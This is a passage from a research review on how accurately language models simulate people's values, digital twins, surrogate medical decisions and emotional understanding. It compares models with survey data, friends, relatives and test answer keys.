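GPT-4o got the direction of the political differences right but greatly exaggerated their size. It reversed the differences between men and women on tradition and self-direction. Among the survey's respondents, conformity, tradition and security became steadily more important with age, while stimulation and hedonism became less important. GPT-4o's personas showed no consistent trend with age.

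Suppose that tradition scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. With the real gender difference, a randomly chosen woman would value tradition more than a randomly chosen man 53% of the time, so knowing someone's gender would barely help predict how much they value tradition. With the exaggerated difference between GPT-4o's personas, the man would value it more 66% of the time. A charity that used these personas to plan an appeal about preserving local customs might aim it at men for no good reason.

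The comparison is inexact because the survey's respondents rated the PVQ portraits, while GPT-4o rated how closely replies to everyday questions matched its persona's thoughts. A gap of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both sets of ratings. A difference in scale could explain why a gap was too large, but it wouldn't by itself turn a small lead for women into a lead for men. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to test them against real respondents to know.

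### Why accuracy for individuals can reward lost variation

*SocioBench* (2025) tests simulated respondents on a larger scale, with over 480,000 records from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. Language models gave the same answer as the person they were simulating only 30–40% of the time. They mostly failed to predict individuals, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about the groups.

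Suppose 50% of a group choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A simulation that drew its answers in these proportions would describe the group perfectly. If nothing else were known about each person, it would match a given person's answer only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always answered A would match 50% of people's answers but would imply that everyone in the group agrees.

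Training a model to maximise accuracy for individuals may therefore make it worse at describing groups, because the safest guess about anyone is the most common answer. In this example, the simulated group leaves out the half of people who would choose B. This conflict shrinks as the model learns more about each person, because it can then predict B for the people who would choose it.

### Do the simulated people's values fit together?

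People who care a great deal about obeying rules seldom put excitement first. Rozen and colleagues tested whether simulated people show the same oppositions between values, using the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, several kinds of prompt and ran each 300 times.

For each set of runs, the researchers mapped the 19 values in the newer version of Schwartz's theory. Values that tended to rise and fall together were close to each other on the map. They then rotated and aligned this map with one based on the human data and added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

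| What the prompt said about the respondent | Difference from the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| One thing the person values, such as obeying all laws | 0.10–0.23 |

Prompts that named a value almost always gave the closest match. Models told to value one thing also rated neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle highly and more distant ones lower, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. So the models had learned which values go together, but the test can't show whether they learned this from people's writing or from the many published accounts of Schwartz's theory.

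Without a persona, GPT-4 ranked following rules first among the 19 values and caring for close others 18th. In the human data, caring for close others ranked first and following rules 16th. When the prompt named a value, the models' average rankings were much closer to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. These correlations are limited evidence that the models describe particular groups accurately, because people in most societies rank values in a broadly similar order. A model could reproduce that order without having learned how values in Poland differ from those in Peru.

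### Simulating a society, one value at a time

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tried the same idea with seven models, some of them newer, and the 40-item PVQ. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly valued one of the ten basic values, such as power or tradition, then combined the answers into a simulated population. The resulting value structure resembled the human one, with similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.88 out of 1. The newer models were not consistently better.

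To build a realistic population, the researchers also needed to know how common each kind of person is. They used earlier research, which found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Representing these people with a model that had no value prompt gave the best results. Average similarity rose to 0.83, from 0.79 when all ten values had equal weight. The improvement is modest, and it depended on human data about the makeup of the society.

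Yehudai and colleagues also compared how values relate to behaviour in real and simulated people. For example, if people who value universalism are more likely to donate to environmental causes, simulated people should be too. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns averaged 0.78 for a game about giving to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing causes to support and 0.39 for helpfulness. The simulated behaviour consisted of questionnaire answers, so even the higher figures don't show that a model could predict what people do.

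In another test, the models received a completed PVQ instead of a statement of which value mattered most. The average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, but some other models did far worse. These weaker models seem able to describe how a tradition-loving person behaves but have trouble identifying one from her answers.

Tests based on correlations also can't detect errors in the average or spread of people's values. If every simulated person moved halfway towards the average, the correlations between values would stay the same. A simulation could therefore reproduce Schwartz's circle while making everyone far too moderate, as in the invented town, or while exaggerating every difference. Researchers would have to check averages and spread separately.

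Naming a value in the prompt doesn't always work as intended either. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to emphasise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. Security is three places away from benevolence on the circle, so the model wasn't just confusing neighbouring values. Benevolence may have risen so little because GPT-4o already scored near the top on it, but that wouldn't explain the jump in security.

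### Making people and models choose under the same limits

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top column and eight in the bottom, so nobody could rate everything highly. Twelve language models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program placed them in columns of the same sizes.

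The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They compared the structure of these viewpoints with that of each model's rankings over ten runs. The results below are for the setting with the least randomness, and the highest possible score in both columns is 1.

| Model | Agreement between its own runs | Similarity to the human structure |
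|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined |

Gemini-2.5-Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, but the structure of its rankings barely resembled the human one. A low similarity score may reflect random variation more than priorities, because the human structure comes from differences between people, while a model's structure comes from differences between runs of the same model. Qwen3-32B has no score because its ten rankings were too similar to reveal a structure.

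A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation for each model. The median was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so even the closest match was weak.

Some of this mismatch may come from the task. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another, based on three runs per wording. Rankings that differ this much can't both closely match the same human ranking. The study is good evidence that these rankings don't reliably reflect human priorities, at least for this small group of participants from 22 countries. The researchers didn't ask the models to predict how a participant would sort the statements, so the study doesn't show whether they could.

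### Other languages and other parts of the world

Asking a language model a question in Arabic or Hindi doesn't necessarily bring its answer closer to those of Arabic or Hindi speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put moral and civic questions to a multilingual model in several languages and compared its answers with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied with the language, but the variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. The match was best for WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries.

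The language of a question is a poor guide to the country it comes from. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Lima, and one in English from almost anywhere. Naming the country in the prompt appears to help more than changing the language, though models still tend to answer like people in a few rich countries.

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon ask whether a multilingual model behaves like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of speakers with different opinions. To test this, they assembled value questions that people had translated into eight European languages. Human translation matters because a clumsy machine translation can change what a question asks, and the model's new answer would then look like a change of values.

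Neither kind of model would necessarily describe groups well. A polyglot's default answer might not match what people in most countries would say, though the model could still predict each country's answers when asked to. A multitude might answer differently in Polish and Swedish without matching the answers of either Poles or Swedes.

The surveys are also harder to trust across very different societies. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 warning by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods that the value scales in the World Values Survey may not measure the same things outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If Nigerians and Norwegians understand a question about obedience differently, a model could look inaccurate for Nigerians partly because the survey measures their values poorly. The shorter Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) used in the European Social Survey has measured values more consistently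 across countries, but this helps only in the region that survey covers. Wightman and colleagues recommend similar tests with the Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro surveys.

One promising way to improve simulations is to base personas on people's values instead of their demographic traits. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out that age, gender and similar traits are only indirect proxies for values. They build personas from people's answers to survey questions about core cultural values, sample personas from the country they want to simulate, and combine the model's answers. This reduced prediction errors across countries, most of all for populations that are poorly represented in the models' training data. But the method requires a good survey of the population's values, and such surveys are often missing where the method would help most.

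## How accurately can a model read one person's values?

If a person hasn't filled in a survey, a model has to infer her values from what she writes, says or does. A basic part of this is identifying the value that a short text expresses. In Chetvergov and colleagues' test on Russian texts, language models identified the value correctly about 68% of the time on average, and the best one, Gemma-4-26B, did so 85.9% of the time.

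### Which values models confuse

Most of the common mistakes ran in one direction.

| Value in the text | Value the models named instead | How often | How often they made the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models often read a demand for fairness to everyone as a wish to be kind to people nearby. When a text was about obeying a rule, they tended to name the safety that the rule brings. They read inherited customs as obedience. Stimulation and hedonism were the only pair they confused about equally often in both directions, which makes sense because an adventure is usually also fun.

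Mistakes that lean in one direction don't cancel out when a program adds up its labels over many texts. Across the test set, the models' labels overstated self-direction, stimulation and hedonism by a combined 4.9 percentage points, and understated security, conformity and tradition by 3.0 points. A program that profiled a devout woman from her messages could rank tradition too low even with ten years of them. The size of the problem depends on the model. One Qwen model, built for writing code, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

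Ordinary writing is probably harder to label than these texts. To build the test, Chetvergov and colleagues had two AI models label about 43,000 candidate texts, and the two agreed on only a third of them. From that third, the researchers picked the 1,000 clearest examples across the values. But the prompt gave the tested models only the names of the values, so definitions might have prevented some mistakes.

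### Readers see different values in the same post

It is less clear that a social media post has one correct label. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) gave 1,079 Americans some training, then had each person rate 30 posts from X, formerly Twitter. Participants rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's newer list, from 0 to 6. The researchers then correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had read the same post.

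| Whose ratings they compared with one person's | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning and adjustment to that person | 0.334 |

All of these numbers are low, partly because of how the measure works. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If one reader sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree about the other 17 values, but the correlation between their ratings is slightly below zero. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare methods rather than as absolute scores.

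Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 600 posts on which readers had agreed unusually closely, so it learned how a typical reader would rate a post. Even before any adjustment for individuals, it predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did. To adapt the predictions to each person, the researchers collected 25 extra ratings from them on posts that had divided readers in an earlier study. If someone saw more caring in those posts than other readers did, their predicted ratings for caring in other posts could then be raised.

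Readers in the study reported what they saw themselves, and none of them tried to guess what another reader would say. The 0.201 therefore measures how much readers differ, and it is weak evidence of how well one could predict another. A husband who had to guess his wife's ratings might do much better, so the study doesn't show that the model understood people better than they understood each other.

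The readers' own values also affected their labels. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A label can therefore reflect the reader as well as the text, and it is weaker evidence of the writer's values, which the researchers never asked the writers about.

### Reading a two-hour interview

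A long interview gives a model much more information about a person. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 interviews, each about two hours long, in which people in China discussed their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, read English translations and picked out the most prominent values. The researchers combined the experts' choices into a top three for each interview, then had four openly available language models name their own top three.

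The best model, Qwen3, scored 56.6 out of 100 for naming the same three values as the experts in any order, while an individual expert scored 58.2 against the other experts. Each matched about 1.7 of the three values. Picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average, a score of 30. The weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 24.9.

Ranking the values was harder for the models. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Qwen3 scored 37.1 and the experts scored 52.0. The order matters because two people with the same top three values may make opposite choices when those values conflict. Twelve interviews are too few to be sure how large either gap is. Combining three models' answers raised the scores by roughly 6 to 11 points, depending on the measure and the combining method.

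All four models named security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may sometimes detect something the experts missed, but may also have picked up a bias in training. An interview about family worries contains plenty of talk about money, illness and schools, and a model could treat every worry as a sign that the speaker values safety. The study can't settle this because it judges the models against the experts' readings, and the experts disagreed a good deal among themselves. It would help to know how the 12 people describe their own values.

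### What a month of chatting revealed

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people, mostly students and young professionals in their twenties, texted a chatbot called Day for one to seven weeks. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants told it about their jobs, dinners and exam stress. They also filled in the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), and a language model then tried to predict their answers from the chats.

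The inferred and self-reported value scores correlated at about 0.58. The model gave the same rating as the participant on 30.1% of the items and was within one point on 63.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would land within one point 44% of the time if all six ratings were equally common. A program that always answered 4 or 5 might do better than random guessing, since people tend to rate many of the portraits as at least somewhat like them.

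The results for single values are more informative. The right-hand column below shows weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Value | Ratings within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for close others | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A secure society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
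| Freedom to form one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the model's ratings for freedom of thought were usually close, but they showed almost nothing about which participants cared about it more. This can happen when nearly everyone in a group gives a value a high rating. Participants' answers to the three portraits for this value also hardly agreed with each other, so there may have been few stable differences between participants to find.

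The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, much like the models that labelled Russian texts. It gave one man a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It also treated silence as a lack of interest, although few people discuss national security with a friend, even if they care about it. Another man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up.

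### Why five people preferred the AI's chart

Yun and colleagues also showed each participant two charts of their values without saying which came from the questionnaire and which from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five chose the AI's. If participants had picked at random, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would happen about 4% of the time, so the questionnaire probably had a real advantage.

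The 25% who chose the AI's chart gave various reasons. One woman realised that she had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. A third participant thought the model had done best on the questions where his own answer had been "it depends". In cases like these, a mismatch between the model and the questionnaire may come from problems with the questionnaire, and the agreement scores would then understate the model's accuracy.

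These five people chose between whole charts, so their choice doesn't show that the model knew them better than they knew themselves. A chart can look right overall while being wrong about several values, and it may also appeal to someone because it is flattering. With only 20 participants, the true share of similar people who would prefer the AI's chart could be from about 9% to 49%.

Participants' explanations are also hard to take at face value, because the model could influence them. After the vote, participants read the model's reasons for each rating, written in the first person as if they were the participant's own. The man who cared about national security read that he didn't really think about it, and started to agree. He may have learned something about himself or given in to a fluent argument. Thirteen of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, which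 is much better evidence of the system's persuasiveness than of its accuracy.

In another part of the study, a model answered questions in each participant's voice, including one about what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated how much the answers sounded like them, from 0 to 100%. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, and those based only on their questionnaire scores averaged 73%. Answers from a persona with random values still got 51%, since many were agreeable enough that anyone might have given them. A single rating also can't show whether an answer matched a participant's opinions, their way of talking, or both.

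Participants often said that an answer matched what they believed but not how they would put it. Small details from the chats, such as one woman's fear of heights, made answers feel personal, even though such a fear reveals little about a person's values.

### Digital twins and simple baselines

A system can also predict a person's answers directly, without first building a profile. In the best-known early result, a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, interview-based simulations reached a normalised accuracy of 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes ways to test AI copies of people's personalities, calls this the strongest evidence of its kind. It adds that matching recorded answers is a narrow achievement, and that a copy might still not convince the person's family.

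A digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about a real person and answers as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides the data to build more than 2,000 of them. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning and background. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The twins answered the same questions, and their answers were compared with the participants' on 164 outcomes.

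| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, divided by the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, the full twins would miss by about 1.5 points and a model that knew nothing about the person by about 1.6. Peng and colleagues did not find that the full twins were significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts.

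The correlations show a little more benefit from the extra information, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns against treating such figures as a limit on what any twin could achieve. People's own answers are noisy, which lowers the correlation however good the model is, and a different design might predict better from the same data.

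### Two meanings of "correlation"

Peng and colleagues calculated their correlations across people, checking for each question whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Park and colleagues calculated their much higher correlations across questions, within one person, so a model can score higher by predicting which questions tend to get high answers from everybody.

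In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the retitled later version of their study, Park and colleagues predicted people's scores on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. Predictions from simulations given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real scores. But their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as if everyone had been given the sample average. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get the general pattern right without any information about the person.

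The same could be true of value profiles. Most people rank caring for those close to them near the top and power near the bottom. A chart that gave everyone this ranking would match most people's questionnaires fairly well, but a daughter couldn't use it to find out whether her father cares more about tradition than her mother does.

### When more information about a person helps

The later version also compares the survey predictions with guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone, which was right 59.3% of the time. Using demographic facts raised accuracy only to 60.4%, and using a short paragraph people had written about themselves raised it to 59.7%. The richest simulations, which had both the interview and other survey answers, reached about 73%. They closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and how consistently people repeated their own answers,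 while demographic facts closed about a twentieth.

This result is much better than Peng and colleagues', and the choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted views on politics, religion and family from interviews and surveys that covered similar topics, although they removed questions that overlapped too closely. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions on unfamiliar subjects from personality tests and economic choices. Knowing that a man goes to church every week helps predict his view of school prayer, but probably not his view of software that sorts job applications.

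A better language model doesn't seem to be the main reason. The interview alone gave about 69% accuracy in both versions of Park and colleagues' study, even though the second used a newer model. The two sets of questions weren't identical, however. An older kind of statistical model also reached 72.6% when it could learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. So the useful part is the information about the person, and a developer may not need a language model to use it.

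Shortening the interview transcripts reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%, which suggests that what people said mattered more than how they said it.

But richer information didn't help when real money was involved. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations that had only demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations leaned too far towards the choice that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that an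 interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious gap for a value model, because we'd hope to predict generosity towards strangers from someone's values.

### How well friends do

A model may not have to be very accurate to judge someone's values about as well as other people do. Friends and relatives also make mistakes, even though they know things about the person that no transcript contains.

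Henrik Dobewall and colleagues (2014) asked Estonians to describe their own values and asked someone who knew each person well to describe that person's values. The two descriptions agreed clearly but not perfectly. Some of that agreement may come from what most people have in common, as it does for models. Kibeom Lee, Michael Ashton and colleagues (2009) also found that people tend to overestimate how much their friends resemble them on the personality traits most closely tied to values, such as honesty and openness.

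In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how accurately a computer model and people's friends and spouses judged their personalities. The model predicted people's Big Five scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook, with an average correlation of 0.56 across people. Friends, who filled in a short questionnaire about them, reached 0.49, and spouses did about as well as the model. These figures are far above 0.197, but they concern broad traits, which average over many answers and are easier to predict than a single opinion. The study also doesn't show whether the model would judge values more accurately than friends or spouses, since values may come up less often in ordinary company than someone's shyness or bad temper.

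Yun and colleagues could have added such a comparison by asking a friend of each participant to fill in the PVQ as the participant would. If the friends had agreed with the participants no better than the model did, the model's score of 0.15 for tradition would look less like a failure of the model and more like a sign that young people seldom show what tradition means to them.

### Guessing what a patient would want

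When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. Researchers can test relatives' guesses by giving both people the same imaginary cases while the patient is still well enough to answer, such as whether the patient would want to be resuscitated after a severe stroke. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 such studies, with nearly 20,000 pairs of answers. The relatives and other representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or if the two had talked about treatment beforehand.

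In a randomised trial with older patients, Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether written instructions helped representatives predict a patient's wishes. Representatives who had read the instructions, or discussed them with the patient, were no more accurate than those who had not. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that one reason for the errors is that people's guesses lean towards what they would want for themselves. The friends who overestimated how alike they were made much the same mistake.

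William Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that a simple baseline, guessing the most common choice, predicted older patients' wishes about as well as their chosen representatives did. The representatives may still be useful for patients with unusual wishes, which the baseline always gets wrong, even if they misjudge some patients with more common wishes.

Patients also change their minds. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of how stable people's preferences about end-of-life care are. In most of the studies, more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences over time. So the relatives' score of 68% is closer to the best achievable score than it looks, though the studies of relatives and of stability used different patients and questions.

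### Could a language model do better than a relative?

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails, messages and medical records, so that it could estimate what treatment he would want. Earlier proposals would have predicted his wishes from those of similar patients. People who decide for a patient can project their own wishes onto him, which a model would not do because it has no treatment wishes of its own. But Peng and colleagues' digital twins relied heavily on what is typical of a person's demographic group, so a model might attribute to an elderly Catholic the wishes it associates with elderly Catholics in general.

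Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) tried a first version of the medical task with 50 invented patients who could no longer decide for themselves. For each, they wrote several value profiles, some as questionnaires and some as short prose descriptions. Language models then recommended for or against a treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's stated values. The scores were highest when the values came as a short description.

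These models were given the patient's values, which relatives find difficult to work out. The patients were also invented, so the scores measure whether a recommendation looked right to an expert, not whether a patient would have agreed with it. The scores therefore can't be compared with Shalowitz and colleagues' 68%. A fair comparison would require a model to predict real patients' answers in the same cases as their relatives, using whatever those patients had written.

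Most people's messages would be a poor source of information about their medical preferences. They are full of dinner plans and complaints about work, and few people text friends about treatments such as ventilators. Yun and colleagues' model treated any subject a person never mentioned as unimportant to them. A model that did the same with a patient's emails might predict that a man who never wrote about his faith would have no religious objection to a treatment, even if he had gone to the same church for forty years and his daughter could have told the doctor so.

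## How well do AI systems model feelings and their part in decisions?

People often show what matters to them by how they react. A man who never writes about his faith might still send an angry message when his parish sells the church. A system that understood feelings could therefore pick up values that a questionnaire or a chat history leaves out. But understanding feelings involves several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. The table separates four of them, using the example of Marta, who applied for a promotion and didn't get it.

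| Ability | Question about Marta | What would show that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a feeling | What does her message to a friend express? | Her own report |
| Predicting a feeling | How will she feel when she hears? | Her report once she has heard |
| Finding the concern behind it | What does she care about that makes her feel this way? | Her reasons, and how she reacts when only that thing is at stake |
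| Predicting its effect on a choice | Will the feeling make her resign? | What she does, compared with what she would have done in a calmer state |

The third ability matters most for a value model because it connects a feeling to something the person treats as important. Most research covers the first two, which are easier to test. The fourth is especially hard to check for one person, since nobody can observe Marta making the same decision both angry and calm.

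### Two reactions to a lost promotion

According to appraisal theory, a person's emotion follows from how they think an event bears on what they care about. For example, people appraise whether an outcome fits their goals, whether they expected it, and whether they could have influenced it. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Amy, who wants to go to a local state college, although her parents prefer a private one. If only the private college accepts her, she is disappointed. A friend who knows the result and sees her disappointment can work out which college she wanted.

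Suppose Marta and her colleague Deniz both apply to head their department, and the job goes to an outsider. Marta is furious because she thinks the director promised it to a friend before the interviews. Deniz is relieved. He applied only because his manager pressed him to, and the job would have taken up the evenings he spends with his children.

A system that knows how appraisals lead to emotions can use Deniz's relief at not getting the job to revise what it inferred from his application. Before the news, it might put an 80% probability on his wanting the job, since he applied for it. Suppose 5% of people who want a job feel relieved when they don't get it, compared with 60% of people who don't want it. The system multiplies 0.80 by 0.05 and 0.20 by 0.60, which gives 0.04 and 0.12. The first is a quarter of the total, so the probability that he wanted the job falls to 25%.

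The calculation can identify a person's goal but not the value behind it. Deniz could feel the same relief whether he wanted to avoid the job for the sake of his children, which would suggest benevolence, or because he likes running his own projects, which would suggest self-direction.

Marta's anger is also ambiguous because it depends on what she believes. If the director convinces her that the outsider was the best candidate, her anger may turn into disappointment, even though she cares about fairness and status as much as before. Seeing her in other situations would help. If she is just as angry when the director passes over a colleague she dislikes, fairness explains her reactions better than ambition does.

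### Can models fill in the missing part of a story?

Gandhi and colleagues built a test of this kind of reasoning. They wrote 20 background stories with a language model's help and produced many versions of each, varying the outcome, how the character appraised it and what they felt. Each question left out one of these and asked for it. For example, a reader might be told that the state college accepted Amy, that she thought she could influence the decision and that she was joyful, and then be asked which college she had wanted.

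The researchers put the 1,280 questions to 567 people, with about 20 answering each one, and treated the most common answer as correct. For questions without pictures of facial expressions, the table compares how often a typical participant agreed with the majority of the others and how often a model did.

| What the reader had to infer | Random guessing | Typical participant | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
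| Emotion, in stories about goals and control | 25% | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Goal | 50% | 86% | 89% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Whether the character felt in control | 50% | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Whether the character felt safe | 50% | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Reasoning step by step before answering raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on goals from 71% to 89%. But a model that outscores the typical participant here doesn't necessarily understand people better than people do. Someone who always gave the most conventional reading of a story would score 100%, while a participant who gave an unusual but honest answer would lose points. Amy is also fictional, so nobody can say how she felt.

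The goal questions come closest to testing what a model of human values needs, and the AI systems did well on them. But they only require choosing between two goals, such as attending one college or the other. Amy might prefer the state college because it is near her family or because it is cheap, and the questions don't test whether a system can tell which.

### Emotional intelligence tests and their answer keys

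Psychologists have designed tests of how well people understand and manage emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

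| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | Picks what someone most likely feels, or what caused a feeling | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Picks the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and research | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone who is upset | Expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
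| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Picks what to think after a setback at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Picks how to respond to an emotional colleague or client | A theory of managing conflict | 75% | 45% |

The last three tests are mainly about handling emotions well, so only the first two directly test whether a system can tell what someone feels.

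The scores also depend on whether the answer key is right about people. One STEU question asks what Alfonso is most likely to feel when a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves, and the options include joy and relief. Either seems possible, but the test accepts only one. Gandhi and colleagues also used appraisal theory to label the emotions in their stories before collecting people's answers. In the stories about safety and expectedness, participants agreed with the majority of other participants 69% of the time, but with the theory's labels only 41% of the time. Some people who scored badly on the STEU may therefore have disagreed with the theory rather than misunderstood other people's feelings.

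The questions for some of these tests are available online and may have been in the models' training data, which could give the models another advantage. Part of the study makes it less likely that this fully explains their scores. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and correct answers for all five tests, and 467 people took one of the original tests and its new version. They scored 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Other participants judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be very similar to an original.

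ChatGPT-4 wrote new emotional situations, and on average people chose the answers it had marked as correct about as often as they chose the official answers on the original tests. But on the test with two emotions per story, people's scores fell from 68% on the original to 47% on ChatGPT-4's version, which included several questions where few people chose the marked answer.

This is good evidence that the models have general knowledge about emotions, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell what a particular person is feeling. The tests aren't very precise for people either. In the new samples, the short version of the STEU had an alpha of only .41, so people who did well on some of its questions often did badly on others.

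### When the writer supplies the answer

Researchers need a person's own account to find out whether a system has misread that person. A majority answer shows only how people usually interpret a situation, and a test's answer key reflects a theory or the judgment of a group of experts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who wrote them. The writers marked every emotion they thought each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

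The researchers measured precision and recall, averaging each over all the emotions. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that the writer also chose, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the reader found. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People like the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
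| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

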